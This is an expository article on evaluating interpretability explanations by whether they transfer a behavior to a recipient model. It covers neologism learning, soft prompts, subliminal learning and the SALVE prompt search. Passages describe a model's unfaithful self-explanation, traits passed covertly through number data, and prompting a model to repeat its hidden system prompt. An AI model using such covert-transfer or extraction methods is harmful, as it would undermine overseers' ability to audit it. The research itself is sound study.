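# Testing interpretability claims by whether they transfer behavior to another system

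## What a transfer test is and what it is compared with

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to explain what an AI system does and why. Most current work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how such a network behaves. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. Their explanation is often a sentence or two of plain English, such as "this model flatters its users" or "this part of the network responds to the names of cities".

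A transfer test is one way to evaluate an explanation of a system's behavior. A researcher gives the explanation to a fresh model or a person (the recipient) who has no other information about the system under study (the target). The researcher then checks whether the recipient shows the described behavior. If the explanation captures what the target does, a recipient who has only that explanation should be able to do it too.

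A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, which may include standing instructions that the user never sees. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one text position while a network processes an input. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

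### Explanations that sound right

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. The researchers had also traced the computation inside the network and found a quite different method. One path approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic guesses that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

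Claude's account was plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing. But it was not faithful, meaning that it did not match the process that produced the behavior. Readers are poor at noticing the difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that people often find a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Explanations that researchers write themselves have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment that Bolukbasi and colleagues ran in 2021 on BERT, an early language model. They picked single numbers in BERT's activations, collected the sentences that drove each number highest, and asked annotators what those sentences had in common. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets collected the same way for random directions, which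 are arbitrary mixtures of all the numbers, but in only 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. So the patterns in the sentences were real, but finding one was not evidence of anything special about the number that the annotators thought they were describing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several widely used interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers used a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the time and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

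Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that the true causes of a model's behavior are mostly unknown, so nobody can compare an explanation with them directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to validate explanations without relying on the researcher's intuition as an unsolved problem. Researchers can instead check something that should follow if the explanation is right.

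### Michie's criterion

The idea of judging an explanation by what its recipient can then do is older than language models. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate:

- Weak: the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also puts what it has learned into symbolic form, such as explicit rules.
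- Ultra-strong: it also teaches what it has learned to a human, who then performs better than a human who studies the training data alone.

*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a project to build software that could tutor human experts in subjects too complex for them to master on their own. The project used chess endgames as its trial case.

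The comparison with "the training data alone" is needed because people also learn from examples, so a student's improvement after a lesson may have nothing to do with the rule it taught. Muggleton and colleagues turned the criterion into a measurement and ran the first experiments on it. One group briefly studies the machine's rule once and then classifies new material. Another group studies only the examples from which the machine learned the rule. The difference in average accuracy between the groups measures how much the rule helped.

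King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines that make scientific discoveries should meet the same standard, because a fluent account may be a rationalization after the fact. The recipient of an interpretability claim learns how a particular model behaves, whereas Michie's student learns about a domain such as chess.

### The steps of the test

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model, which now tends to answer questions in rhyme. A transfer test of an explanation for this behavior goes as follows.

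1. State the behavior, with a scoring rule that decides whether any given reply rhymes.
2. Write the explanation, for example "this model answers in rhyming couplets".
3. Choose a recipient that does not already behave this way.
4. Hand over the explanation and nothing else about the target.
5. Score the recipient's replies to new questions, which played no part in producing the explanation.
6. Repeat with a control explanation: an empty text, a random one, or one that describes some other model.

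The rule against giving the recipient anything besides the explanation guards against leakage, in which the supposed explanation contains the answer or the raw data. Pasting ten of the target's poems into the recipient's prompt would probably make it rhyme, but this would show only that it can imitate poems. Leakage is a bigger problem when questions have definite answers. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) passes one model's chain of thought to other models and checks whether they reach the same answer. A chain of thought often states its conclusion, so a separate model first deletes any explicit statement of the answer.

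New questions matter because an explanation may fit only the cases that inspired it. In the BERT experiment, annotators confidently described the same number in three incompatible ways, depending on which collection of texts the sentences came from. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models develop during training, warns of an "illusion of understanding" when they validate explanations only on the kind of data that produced them.

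The test needs a control explanation because recipients respond to all sorts of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a check must be able to refute an explanation, or it would count in favor of almost any explanation. If any odd instruction makes the recipient rhyme, the rhymes are not evidence for the explanation being tested. An empty text shows the recipient's ordinary behavior. A mismatched text of similar length and tone is a stricter control because it also shows how much of the effect comes from receiving any unusual instruction.

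### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores are hard to compare across behaviors, so it helps to express the result as a share of the distance that the recipient had to travel:

gap closed = (recipient with explanation − recipient without) ÷ (target − recipient without)

Suppose the target rhymes in 90% of its replies and the recipient rhymes in 10% without the explanation and 70% with it. The explanation closes 60 points of the 80-point gap, or 75%. A mismatched explanation, such as one about a model that talks like a pirate, serves as a control. It raises the recipient's rate to 20%, which closes 10 points of the gap, or 12.5%. The real explanation does far better than the control, probably because of its content.

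A score of zero means the explanation changed nothing. A negative score means it moved the recipient away from the target, and a score above 100% means the recipient overshot the target. The score is less precise when the gap is small. With 100 test questions, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, or about eleven points of gap closed. If the target rhymed in only 20% of replies, the whole gap would be ten points, and 100 questions would hardly be enough to distinguish a good explanation from a useless one.

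The share of the gap closed also depends on what is used as the target. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put a model's description of a concept it has learned into a prompt and measure the effect, which they call plug-in evaluation. They report the share of the gap closed, but they measure the gap up to the examples that taught the model the concept, and the model's own behavior may not match those examples. If the examples in the invented case rhymed every time and the gap were measured up to them, the same recipient would have closed 60 points out of 90, or 67%, with no change in its behavior.

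A recipient can also match the target's average rate without following the same rule. Suppose the target rhymes unless a question contains a number, and one in ten test questions contains one. A recipient that rhymes at random 90% of the time, whether or not the question contains a number, would close the entire gap in the average rate. Comparing the two systems question by question would show the difference, as would reporting separate scores for questions with and without numbers.

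### Who receives the explanation

The cleanest recipient is the target model before it was changed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses a model prompted to love a certain animal as the target and the same model without that prompt as the recipient. The two have identical weights and abilities, so the explanation has to account only for the change. But they also share the same quirks, so a text might work on the recipient through an association that means nothing to other models or people.

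A model from another family, which a different developer has trained on different data, is less likely to share those quirks. Pal and colleagues use five models of very different sizes, but this makes failure harder to interpret, because the recipient may be too weak to do what a good explanation describes. A very capable recipient may instead fill in from general knowledge what the explanation leaves out. Two models can also agree on a meaning that people do not share. Hewitt and colleagues found that asking Google's small Gemma model for a "lack answer" makes its replies much shorter, which no English speaker would expect, and that the request has the same effect on Gemini. Gemini is also a Google model, so this is a weak example of transfer between families.

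Interpretability is ultimately for people, but as recipients they are slow, expensive and varied, and nobody can erase one explanation from a person's memory before trying another. An explanation that helps a programmer may be useless to a doctor, so a result with human recipients holds for a particular population. Muggleton and colleagues name that population explicitly in their definitions.

In a transfer test the recipient has to perform the behavior, whereas in other studies it has to predict the behavior, which is a separate skill. Someone who reads "it rhymes unless the question contains a number" can predict which of the target's replies will rhyme and still be unable to write a couplet. A model instructed to write like a nursery book may rhyme well but be unable to predict when the target would. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise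 lists predicting a model and making better decisions with its help as different uses of an explanation. Michie's criterion tests performance, since his student has to do the task.

### Prediction, ablation and steering

Claude's account of its arithmetic, that it carries the 1, would pass a transfer test. A child taught to carry the 1 will answer 95, just as Claude does. The explanation closes the whole gap between the child's answer and Claude's, even though Claude does not use that procedure. Because an explanation can reproduce a behavior without identifying its cause, transfer tests should be compared with other ways of testing explanations.

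A prediction test measures simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the target's outputs. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses, a predictor sees a question, the target's answer to it and a new question about the same material, and guesses what the target will answer. It then guesses again with the explanation, and any gain in accuracy is credited to the explanation. This test can detect an explanation that is wrong about when a behavior occurs, like the one that missed the rule about numbers. It would be unlikely to detect a problem with the story about carrying the 1, because that story correctly predicts Claude's correct sums.

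In ablation, a researcher removes or overwrites part of the target network, often by setting an activation to zero, and looks at what behavior disappears. Anthropic did something close to this when Claude was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" concept from the activations, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence that a part is necessary for a behavior. Ablation can miss parts that matter, though, because networks often contain backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes cases where researchers remove such a part and the behavior continues because another part has taken over.

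Steering adds something to a model's activations, whereas ablation removes something. The researcher chooses a direction *d* in activation space and a strength α, and replaces an activation *a* with *a* + α*d* while the model runs. If the behavior appears, the direction was sufficient to produce it, at least in that context. When Anthropic's researchers injected the concept "green" at the same point in the poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Steering can be fragile. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effect depends heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model, and a vector may activate a correlated feature that nobody intended. Steering also works without a verbal description, so a vector can make a model rhyme even if the researcher's label for it is wrong. In a transfer test, the recipient gets only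 the verbal description.

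## Descriptions placed in a model's prompt

The simplest way to give a model an explanation is to put it in the prompt. An experimenter can then swap in another explanation and ask the same questions again.

### Scoring an instruction by following it

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, used prompts to score descriptions of tasks. They showed a language model five pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "cat" and "cats", and asked it what the instruction had been. Then they gave its answer, without the pairs, to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and scored the outputs on 100 new inputs, a measure they called execution accuracy. Across 24 tasks, InstructGPT's own instructions scored 43.6 on average and people's instructions scored 66.4. Instructions from the original GPT-3, which lacked that fine-tuning, scored 6.5.

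A more common method compares the wording with a reference text. This gives some credit to "Write an output for every input", which has the form of an instruction but no content. Execution accuracy gives such instructions very little credit.

Scoring a description by having a model follow it can also give misleading results. "Add 's' to the end of each word" is a poor account of English plurals, but InstructGPT, when given this instruction, turned "life" into "lives". It could already form plurals, so the flawed instruction got credit for the correct answer. In another task, which was to put sentences into the passive voice, InstructGPT nearly always wrote an instruction to swap the subject and the object, which is about half of what is needed. These instructions scored lower than GPT-3's attempts, which were often just "The friend wrote the following output:". This text contains no instruction,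 but it apparently led InstructGPT to rephrase sentences in the passive.

### Training a single new word

Instruction induction describes a pattern that anyone can look for in the examples. Hewitt and colleagues wanted descriptions of what a model has learned in training, which is harder to see. Their method, neologism learning, goes back to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues for new words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share.

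A language model starts by converting each word or word fragment in its prompt into a vector, called an embedding. For a concept such as flattery, Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to the vocabulary of Google's small Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only that word's embedding. They froze all the other weights, so Gemma behaves exactly as before unless the new word is in the prompt.

1. Take a question from a public collection and have a strong model answer it with the added request "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible."
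2. Replace that request with "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is the new word. Gemma cannot read this label, because the word reaches the network only as a vector. The vector starts as a copy of the embedding of "single", which has nothing to do with flattery.
3. Adjust the vector until the flattering answer becomes more probable and Gemma's ordinary answer less probable.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model and spelled out the quantity that training minimizes. Write Δ(*y*) for the change in the log-probability of an answer *y* since training began. Then

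loss = −log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)]) − log σ(βΔ(chosen))

where "chosen" is the answer that shows the concept, "rejected" is its counterpart without the concept, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards a growing preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. A model could achieve that by making both answers less probable and the rejected one especially so, and the second term discourages this. The choice of loss matters a good deal. When Hewitt and colleagues simply trained the word to imitate the chosen answers, it closed 70% of the gap on average instead of 92%.

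They did this for seven simple concepts. Each word had 2,100 training examples (700 questions with three answers each), and they used 100 other questions for testing.

### Asking the model what the word means

The training data never defines the new word, but Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about it in two ways. They asked for a list of synonyms, and they asked twelve questions, such as what ~flattery responses are like or what instruction would cause them. Each question ended with "Give me a ~flattery answer", because the word had appeared only in that sentence during training. The researchers also wrote the first few words of each reply so that Gemma would comply. The larger Gemini-2.5-Flash then compared the twelve replies with Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the word, and condensed the twelve into one instruction.

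Plug-in evaluation replaces the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the long instruction. The target is therefore Gemma with the new word, and the recipient is the same Gemma with a description of that word. The table shows what percentage of the gap between Gemma's ordinary behavior and the training examples is closed.

| Concept | Ordinary → training examples | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
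|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 → 1,512 words | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 787 → 90 words | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 42.9 → 1.2 sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Overuse of "like" | 0.3% → 9.0% of words | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattery | 1.6 → 8.5 out of 10 | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 1.3 → 9.1 out of 10 | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 → 7.6 out of 10 | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
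| Average | | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro, acting as a judge, gave the scores out of 10.

An average of 83% is impressive for text about a vector that nobody had defined in words. Hewitt and colleagues also tried putting ten worked examples in Gemma's prompt for five of the concepts. The examples closed 46% of the gap, while the long descriptions closed an average of 87% on the same five.

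The average is hard to interpret, however, because a full score means matching the training examples, and some words fell short of those themselves. The word for long answers never worked very well. It got Gemma to write 1,046 words, and its description got Gemma to write 1,061. The description therefore matches the word's effect nearly perfectly but scores only 39%. If a full score instead means matching the word's own effect, the descriptions close about 91% of the gap on average, though the one for "like" stays at 31%.

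Overshooting distorts the average in the other direction. The description of short answers produced replies of 23 words, while the word itself produced replies of 54. Replies less than half as long as the target's don't match it, but they score higher than a perfect match would, and the surplus helps offset the failure on "like".

The synonyms did far worse, including some that any English speaker would accept. Gemma gave "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" as synonyms for the long-answer word. Asking for a detailed answer made the replies slightly shorter, and the other two words closed 11% and 13% of the gap. Gemma already writes nearly 800 words by default, so asking for detail may add little. A low score therefore does not show that a synonym is wrong.

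### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The "lack answer" is the opposite case, an apparently wrong word with a good score. It came out of an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which is an invention, and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and "void" among others. The researchers then asked ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's mean length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the gap closed is

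(42.9 − 15.8) ÷ (42.9 − 1.2) = 27.1 ÷ 41.7 ≈ 65%

The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was brief but not a single sentence. After a few words of introduction, it read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that people see as unrelated but that cause the same behavior in models. For example, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer moved it a quarter of the way to the flattery in the training data.

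It is less clear how much the effect depends on the word "lack". Gemma's other synonyms for the single-sentence word had widely varying effects in the same request. "Statement" closed 86% of the gap, "text" 60%, "citation" about 14% and "record" none of it. The result for "record" shows that the odd phrasing alone does not shorten replies. But "text" did almost as well as "lack", and it doesn't mean anything like brevity either. All of these words came from Gemma's answers about the new word, so nouns picked at random would be a better control.

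Even if "lack" survived that control, it would be a poor explanation for a person. Someone who reads that a model "gives lack answers" could not predict what the next answer will look like. The word starts to make sense once they see the tiramisu recipe, which lacks most of what a recipe needs, but a transfer test is supposed to guard against this kind of after-the-fact plausibility. When the recipient is a model, a pass shows that the text carries the behavior to similar models. It does not show that people understand the text, which would have to be tested on people who have not yet seen any of the model's replies.

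This problem is easier to overlook with the long descriptions because they are in ordinary English. A recipient may respond to a phrase for reasons no human reader would guess, while the reader takes the good score as confirmation of their own reading of the description.

### What a coarse score misses

The description of the wrong-answer concept is bad, yet it has the highest score in the table, 127%. The strong model that wrote the training answers was instructed to be "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". The description specifies a tone that is either "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or unhelpful and brief, and replies that are often one random word from a list or a random string of characters. It also suggests cut-off answers and misspellings, but it contains no instruction to give false answers.

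The judge rated how incorrect the replies were. A random word is an incorrect answer to nearly any question, so replies under this description scored 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the word itself and 7.6 for the training answers. The score cannot distinguish a model that states falsehoods from one that produces gibberish. For anyone worried about a deceptive model, this distinction matters most, because people notice gibberish but may well believe a fluent falsehood.

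Gemma's twelve replies show how the description went wrong. Every question ended with a request for a wrong answer, including the ones that asked for an honest account of Gemma's behavior, so if the word worked, that account should have been wrong too. In one reply, Gemma proposed answering every question with a word from a list that included "banana" and "purple", and this list ended up in the final description. Another reply came much closer to showing the real behavior. In it, Gemma claimed with great excitement that a really big spoon was a reliable way to measure the water in a glass, but the summary mentioned only the excitement and omitted the false claim.

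The flattery description scored 100% but contains a similar error. It correctly instructs the recipient to compliment the user, but adds that the recipient should describe its own behavior with at least three superlatives, such as "brilliant" and "captivating". The training instruction mentions only flattering the user. Gemma had been answering questions about itself, so some of its praise was about itself, and the summary turned this into a rule. A judge who rates flattery has no reason to deduct points for the self-praise.

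A second measure would catch much of this. For example, counting complete sentences would reveal the problem with the wrong-answer description. Someone could also show a judge two unlabeled replies, one from the target and one from the recipient, and ask which is which. If the judge does no better than chance over many questions, the two systems match much more closely than equal averages alone would show.

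### Where the descriptions came from

The questionnaire also doesn't separate describing a behavior from displaying it. When asked about the "like" word, Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and said that such responses focus on individual elements. It did not say that they overuse "like", but its replies were full of "like" and "you know". The final description does tell the recipient to use such fillers, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based this instruction on the fillers in Gemma's replies.

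If so, Gemma's knowledge of its own behavior contributed little to the 32% for this concept. Gemini had a sample of the behavior and described it, much as InstructGPT described pairs of words. The same explanation could apply equally well to the flattery replies, since nearly all of them flatter someone. The resulting text may still be a good description, but the claim that a model can say what it has learned needs stronger evidence. In a simple control, Gemini could write instructions from ordinary replies that Gemma gave to prompts containing the new word but no questions about its meaning. If those instructions scored as well as the originals, the questions would have added nothing.

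The word a vector starts from also affects how the model describes it after training. The "like" vector began as a copy of "single", and all five of its synonyms are near-synonyms of "single". The vector for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" as synonyms. The single-sentence word also began as "accurate", and when Gemma described it, one reply gave an example of an "accurate" answer, in quotation marks. Training the same concept from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help separate what the vector learned from where it started.

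All seven concepts also began as English instructions, so a short and accurate English description was available from the start. Hewitt and colleagues trained another word to mean answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model, a quality that has no ordinary name. With the word in its prompt, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples instead. However, the researchers scored descriptions only for the seven simple concepts. A useful description of this harder concept would be much stronger evidence that people can learn something new from the method.

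### Follow-ups and longer prompts

Park and colleagues trained two words on Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%. When asked about the second word, Mistral produced sensible synonyms such as "childlike" and "simple", but also made-up words such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues did not score these descriptions by putting them back into a prompt, but they did test the original English instructions used to produce the training data, which closed 94.8% and 85.7% of the gap, respectively. So even the exact instruction need not score 100%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction also closed much more of the gap than the word did, so a correct account of the training data can be an inaccurate account of what the model learned from it.

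*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also trains the new word on questions about its meaning, so later answers to such questions would no longer be spontaneous. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new embedding on written definitions of a concept, then uses it to steer a frozen model's behavior. The model shows more of the behavior when the prompt asserts the concept and less when the prompt negates it.

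A new word of this kind is a soft prompt of length one. Soft prompts are sequences of trained vectors that take the place of words in a prompt, and longer ones have proved harder to describe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained 256 vectors to make a model solve mathematics problems like a version of itself that had been trained further with rewards. Their score was much finer than a word count. It compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to each possible next word, at every point in the same set of answers. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify its work closed at most 2.1%.

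Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. This goes further than their result supports, since better instructions may exist. Their score is also strict. A recipient could check its work at all the right moments and still leave most of the gap in next-word probabilities because it phrased the checks differently. Instructions to check intermediate results scored about 2% on this measure, but that description might score close to 100% on a count of checks.

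*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes the control that the questionnaire lacked. Its soft prompts help a model find objects in images such as aerial photographs. When asked directly what the vectors mean, the model usually names the token they started from, a blank space. The researchers therefore had the model describe the objects in the training images with the soft prompt active, condensed the descriptions into one instruction, and gave that instruction to the model without the soft prompt. Detection accuracy rose from 10.8 to 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The soft prompt itself reached 14.7, so the instruction closed about 44% of the gap. Repeating the whole procedure without the soft prompt gave 12.2, which closed about 36%, so most of the improvement came from having the model describe the images, with or without the soft prompt. Using the soft prompt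 during the description step improved accuracy on ten of the 20 image collections and reduced it on the other ten.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into English. They tested the translations as prompts on tasks that the translator had not seen. The translations reached about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, and 84% of them did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The translations also worked on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, so they do not depend on quirks of the model that produced them. The true task descriptions did only somewhat better than the translations, so much of the gap from the soft prompts is probably due to the limits of short instructions on these tasks.

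The translator learned from descriptions of tasks, and Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that its output describes what a soft prompt is for, not how it works. They generate ten translations of each soft prompt and keep the one that works best on the training questions. To get candidate texts without training a translator, Hu and colleagues put the soft prompt where a model's standing instructions normally go and ask the model to repeat those instructions word for word.

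## Prompts found by searching for what reproduces a behavior

In the studies so far, researchers obtained a description first and scored it afterwards. They can also use the score to guide the writing, by generating many candidate texts, trying each one on a recipient, and keeping the wording that best reproduces the behavior. Hu and colleagues did this in a case where reading the training data doesn't help because the data contain only numbers.

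### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that do not visibly express it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, lay out the usual experiment:

1. A teacher model receives standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that begin "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
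2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. Given 796, 689 and 494, for example, it might add 873, 762, 654 and 546.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is a copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

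When the effect occurs, the student names cats much more often than it did before training, sometimes with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues also found that language models could not identify the animal by inspecting the numbers. So the numbers carry a behavior from one model to another, but nobody learns anything from reading them. They would still pass a transfer test that accepted any material as an explanation.

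The effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the add-on size that worked best, 50.4% of a student's replies named wolves when it had the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% did when that prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Subliminal learning also works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

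### Why the numbers identify the prompt

The teacher's prompt affects the numbers, even if no reader can see the effect. Hu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this effect is enough to identify the prompt.

Write *x* for a request to continue a list, *y* for a reply, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) for the probability that the model gives this reply when its system prompt is *s*. The teacher's actual prompt is *s*\*. Now take the original model, put some candidate prompt *s* in place, and measure how improbable it finds the teacher's replies on average:

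L(*s*) = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)]

This is the loss that fine-tuning normally reduces by changing the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the prompt varies. E stands for the average over requests and over replies that the teacher gives under *s*\*. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*\*) splits the loss in two:

L(*s*) = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*\*)] + E[log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*\*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)]

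The first term is the entropy of the teacher's replies, which measures how random they are. It is the same for every candidate prompt. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The teacher's own prompt makes it zero, so no other prompt can have a lower loss.

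Suppose the teacher's next digit is 3 or 7 with equal probability, so its entropy is 0.693. If a candidate prompt makes the model write 3 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2, the loss is 0.916. This exceeds the entropy by 0.223, which is the KL divergence.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- A prompt produced the teacher's trait, and the candidates run on the same model with the same weights.
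- The teacher samples its replies from its full range of probabilities. The settings for Alibaba's Qwen model in the experiments below exclude improbable tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) and penalize repetition, and the filter then removes some replies.
- The loss is an average over unlimited data. The experiments have 10,000 examples.
- For *s*\* to be the only minimum, no other prompt may produce exactly the same probabilities. Hu and colleagues extend a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues to show that such coincidences have probability zero. The theorem covers networks with smooth internal functions whose weights start from a continuous random draw and then go through a finite number of training steps. It treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

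The uniqueness has limited practical use. "You love cats" and "You adore cats" have different losses, but the proof puts no lower limit on the difference. It also doesn't imply that the prompt with the second-lowest loss means something similar to the best one. A search that gets close to the minimum might therefore end on a paraphrase or on nonsense, and only experiments can show which.

### How SALVE searches

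Nobody can score every possible prompt, and words cannot be adjusted by small amounts the way weights can. SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) avoids this problem by starting from a soft prompt.

1. Put 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt normally goes, freeze the model's weights, and adjust the vectors for 2,500 steps to make the teacher's replies more probable.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt. This often works, but the model may also fall back on "You are a helpful assistant" or repeat the request itself.
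3. Build up the wording one sentence at a time. Begin with four empty drafts and have the model propose 16 next sentences for each. Remove the soft prompt, use each extended draft as an ordinary system prompt, and compute the loss on 256 training examples. Keep the four best drafts and repeat, for up to 12 rounds.
4. Return whichever draft had the lowest loss in any round.

Step 3 is in effect up to 768 small transfer tests with the original model as the recipient. Searching sentence by sentence is practical because the loss of the first few sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt well. A run takes about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU.

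One prompt that SALVE found in the cat data begins "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats." The wording differs from the teacher's prompt, but anyone who read SALVE's prompt would know what to expect from the teacher.

### Prompts that fit and prompts that explain

Hu and colleagues made datasets for four animals (cat, dog, eagle and owl) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran each search method five times per animal. The table gives each method's averages over its 20 runs. The preference rate is how often the model, with the prompt in place, names the target animal when asked for its favorite animal.

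| Prompt | Loss | Loss gap closed | Preference rate | Preference gap closed | Runs that name the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.523 | 0% | 0.04 | 0% | |
| Teacher's original | 0.410 | 100% | 0.98 | 100% | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 0.88 | 89% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 0.38 | 36% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 0.09 | 5% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 55% | 0.07 | 3% | 0 of 20 |
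| GCG | 0.470 | 47% | 0.07 | 3% | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | −25% | 0.09 | 5% | 0 of 20 |

GBDA, PGD and GCG choose a prompt's tokens directly using the model's gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. In OPRO, another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposes prompts after seeing examples and earlier scores. LARGO, which SALVE extends, also verbalizes a soft prompt, but without the sentence-by-sentence search.

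The shares of the loss gap for SALVE and GBDA are

SALVE: (0.523 − 0.437) ÷ (0.523 − 0.410) = 0.086 ÷ 0.113 ≈ 76%

GBDA: (0.523 − 0.452) ÷ (0.523 − 0.410) = 0.071 ÷ 0.113 ≈ 63%

The losses are not far apart, but SALVE's prompts nearly always produce the preference, while GBDA's hardly ever do. GBDA's best prompt for the cat data is a jumble that includes "steam doctors", "Bermuda" and "chocolates". It exploits the way this particular model reacts to strings of tokens, and its effect on number lists doesn't extend to questions about animals, so it is not an explanation. Judged by loss alone, it would look like a slightly worse explanation than SALVE's paragraph about loving cats.

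The preference rate is therefore the more informative test. It is also fair, because the search used only number lists and did not reward prompts for changing the model's answers about animals. A rate of 0.88 on those questions is thus evidence of how the prompt affects a kind of input the search did not use. GBDA's prompts fail on the same questions, which shows why a transfer test needs to include them.

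On the owl data, LARGO's prompts closed 66% of the loss gap on average and SALVE's closed 74%. LARGO's prompts never named owls and left the preference rate at 0.02, while SALVE's raised it to 1.00. The best of LARGO's five prompts describes a passionate enthusiast for "Bumblebee like birds". Apparently, general enthusiasm for some flying creature accounts for much of the teacher prompt's effect on the numbers, and the choice of creature accounts for little. The detail people care about can therefore account for only the last few points of the loss.

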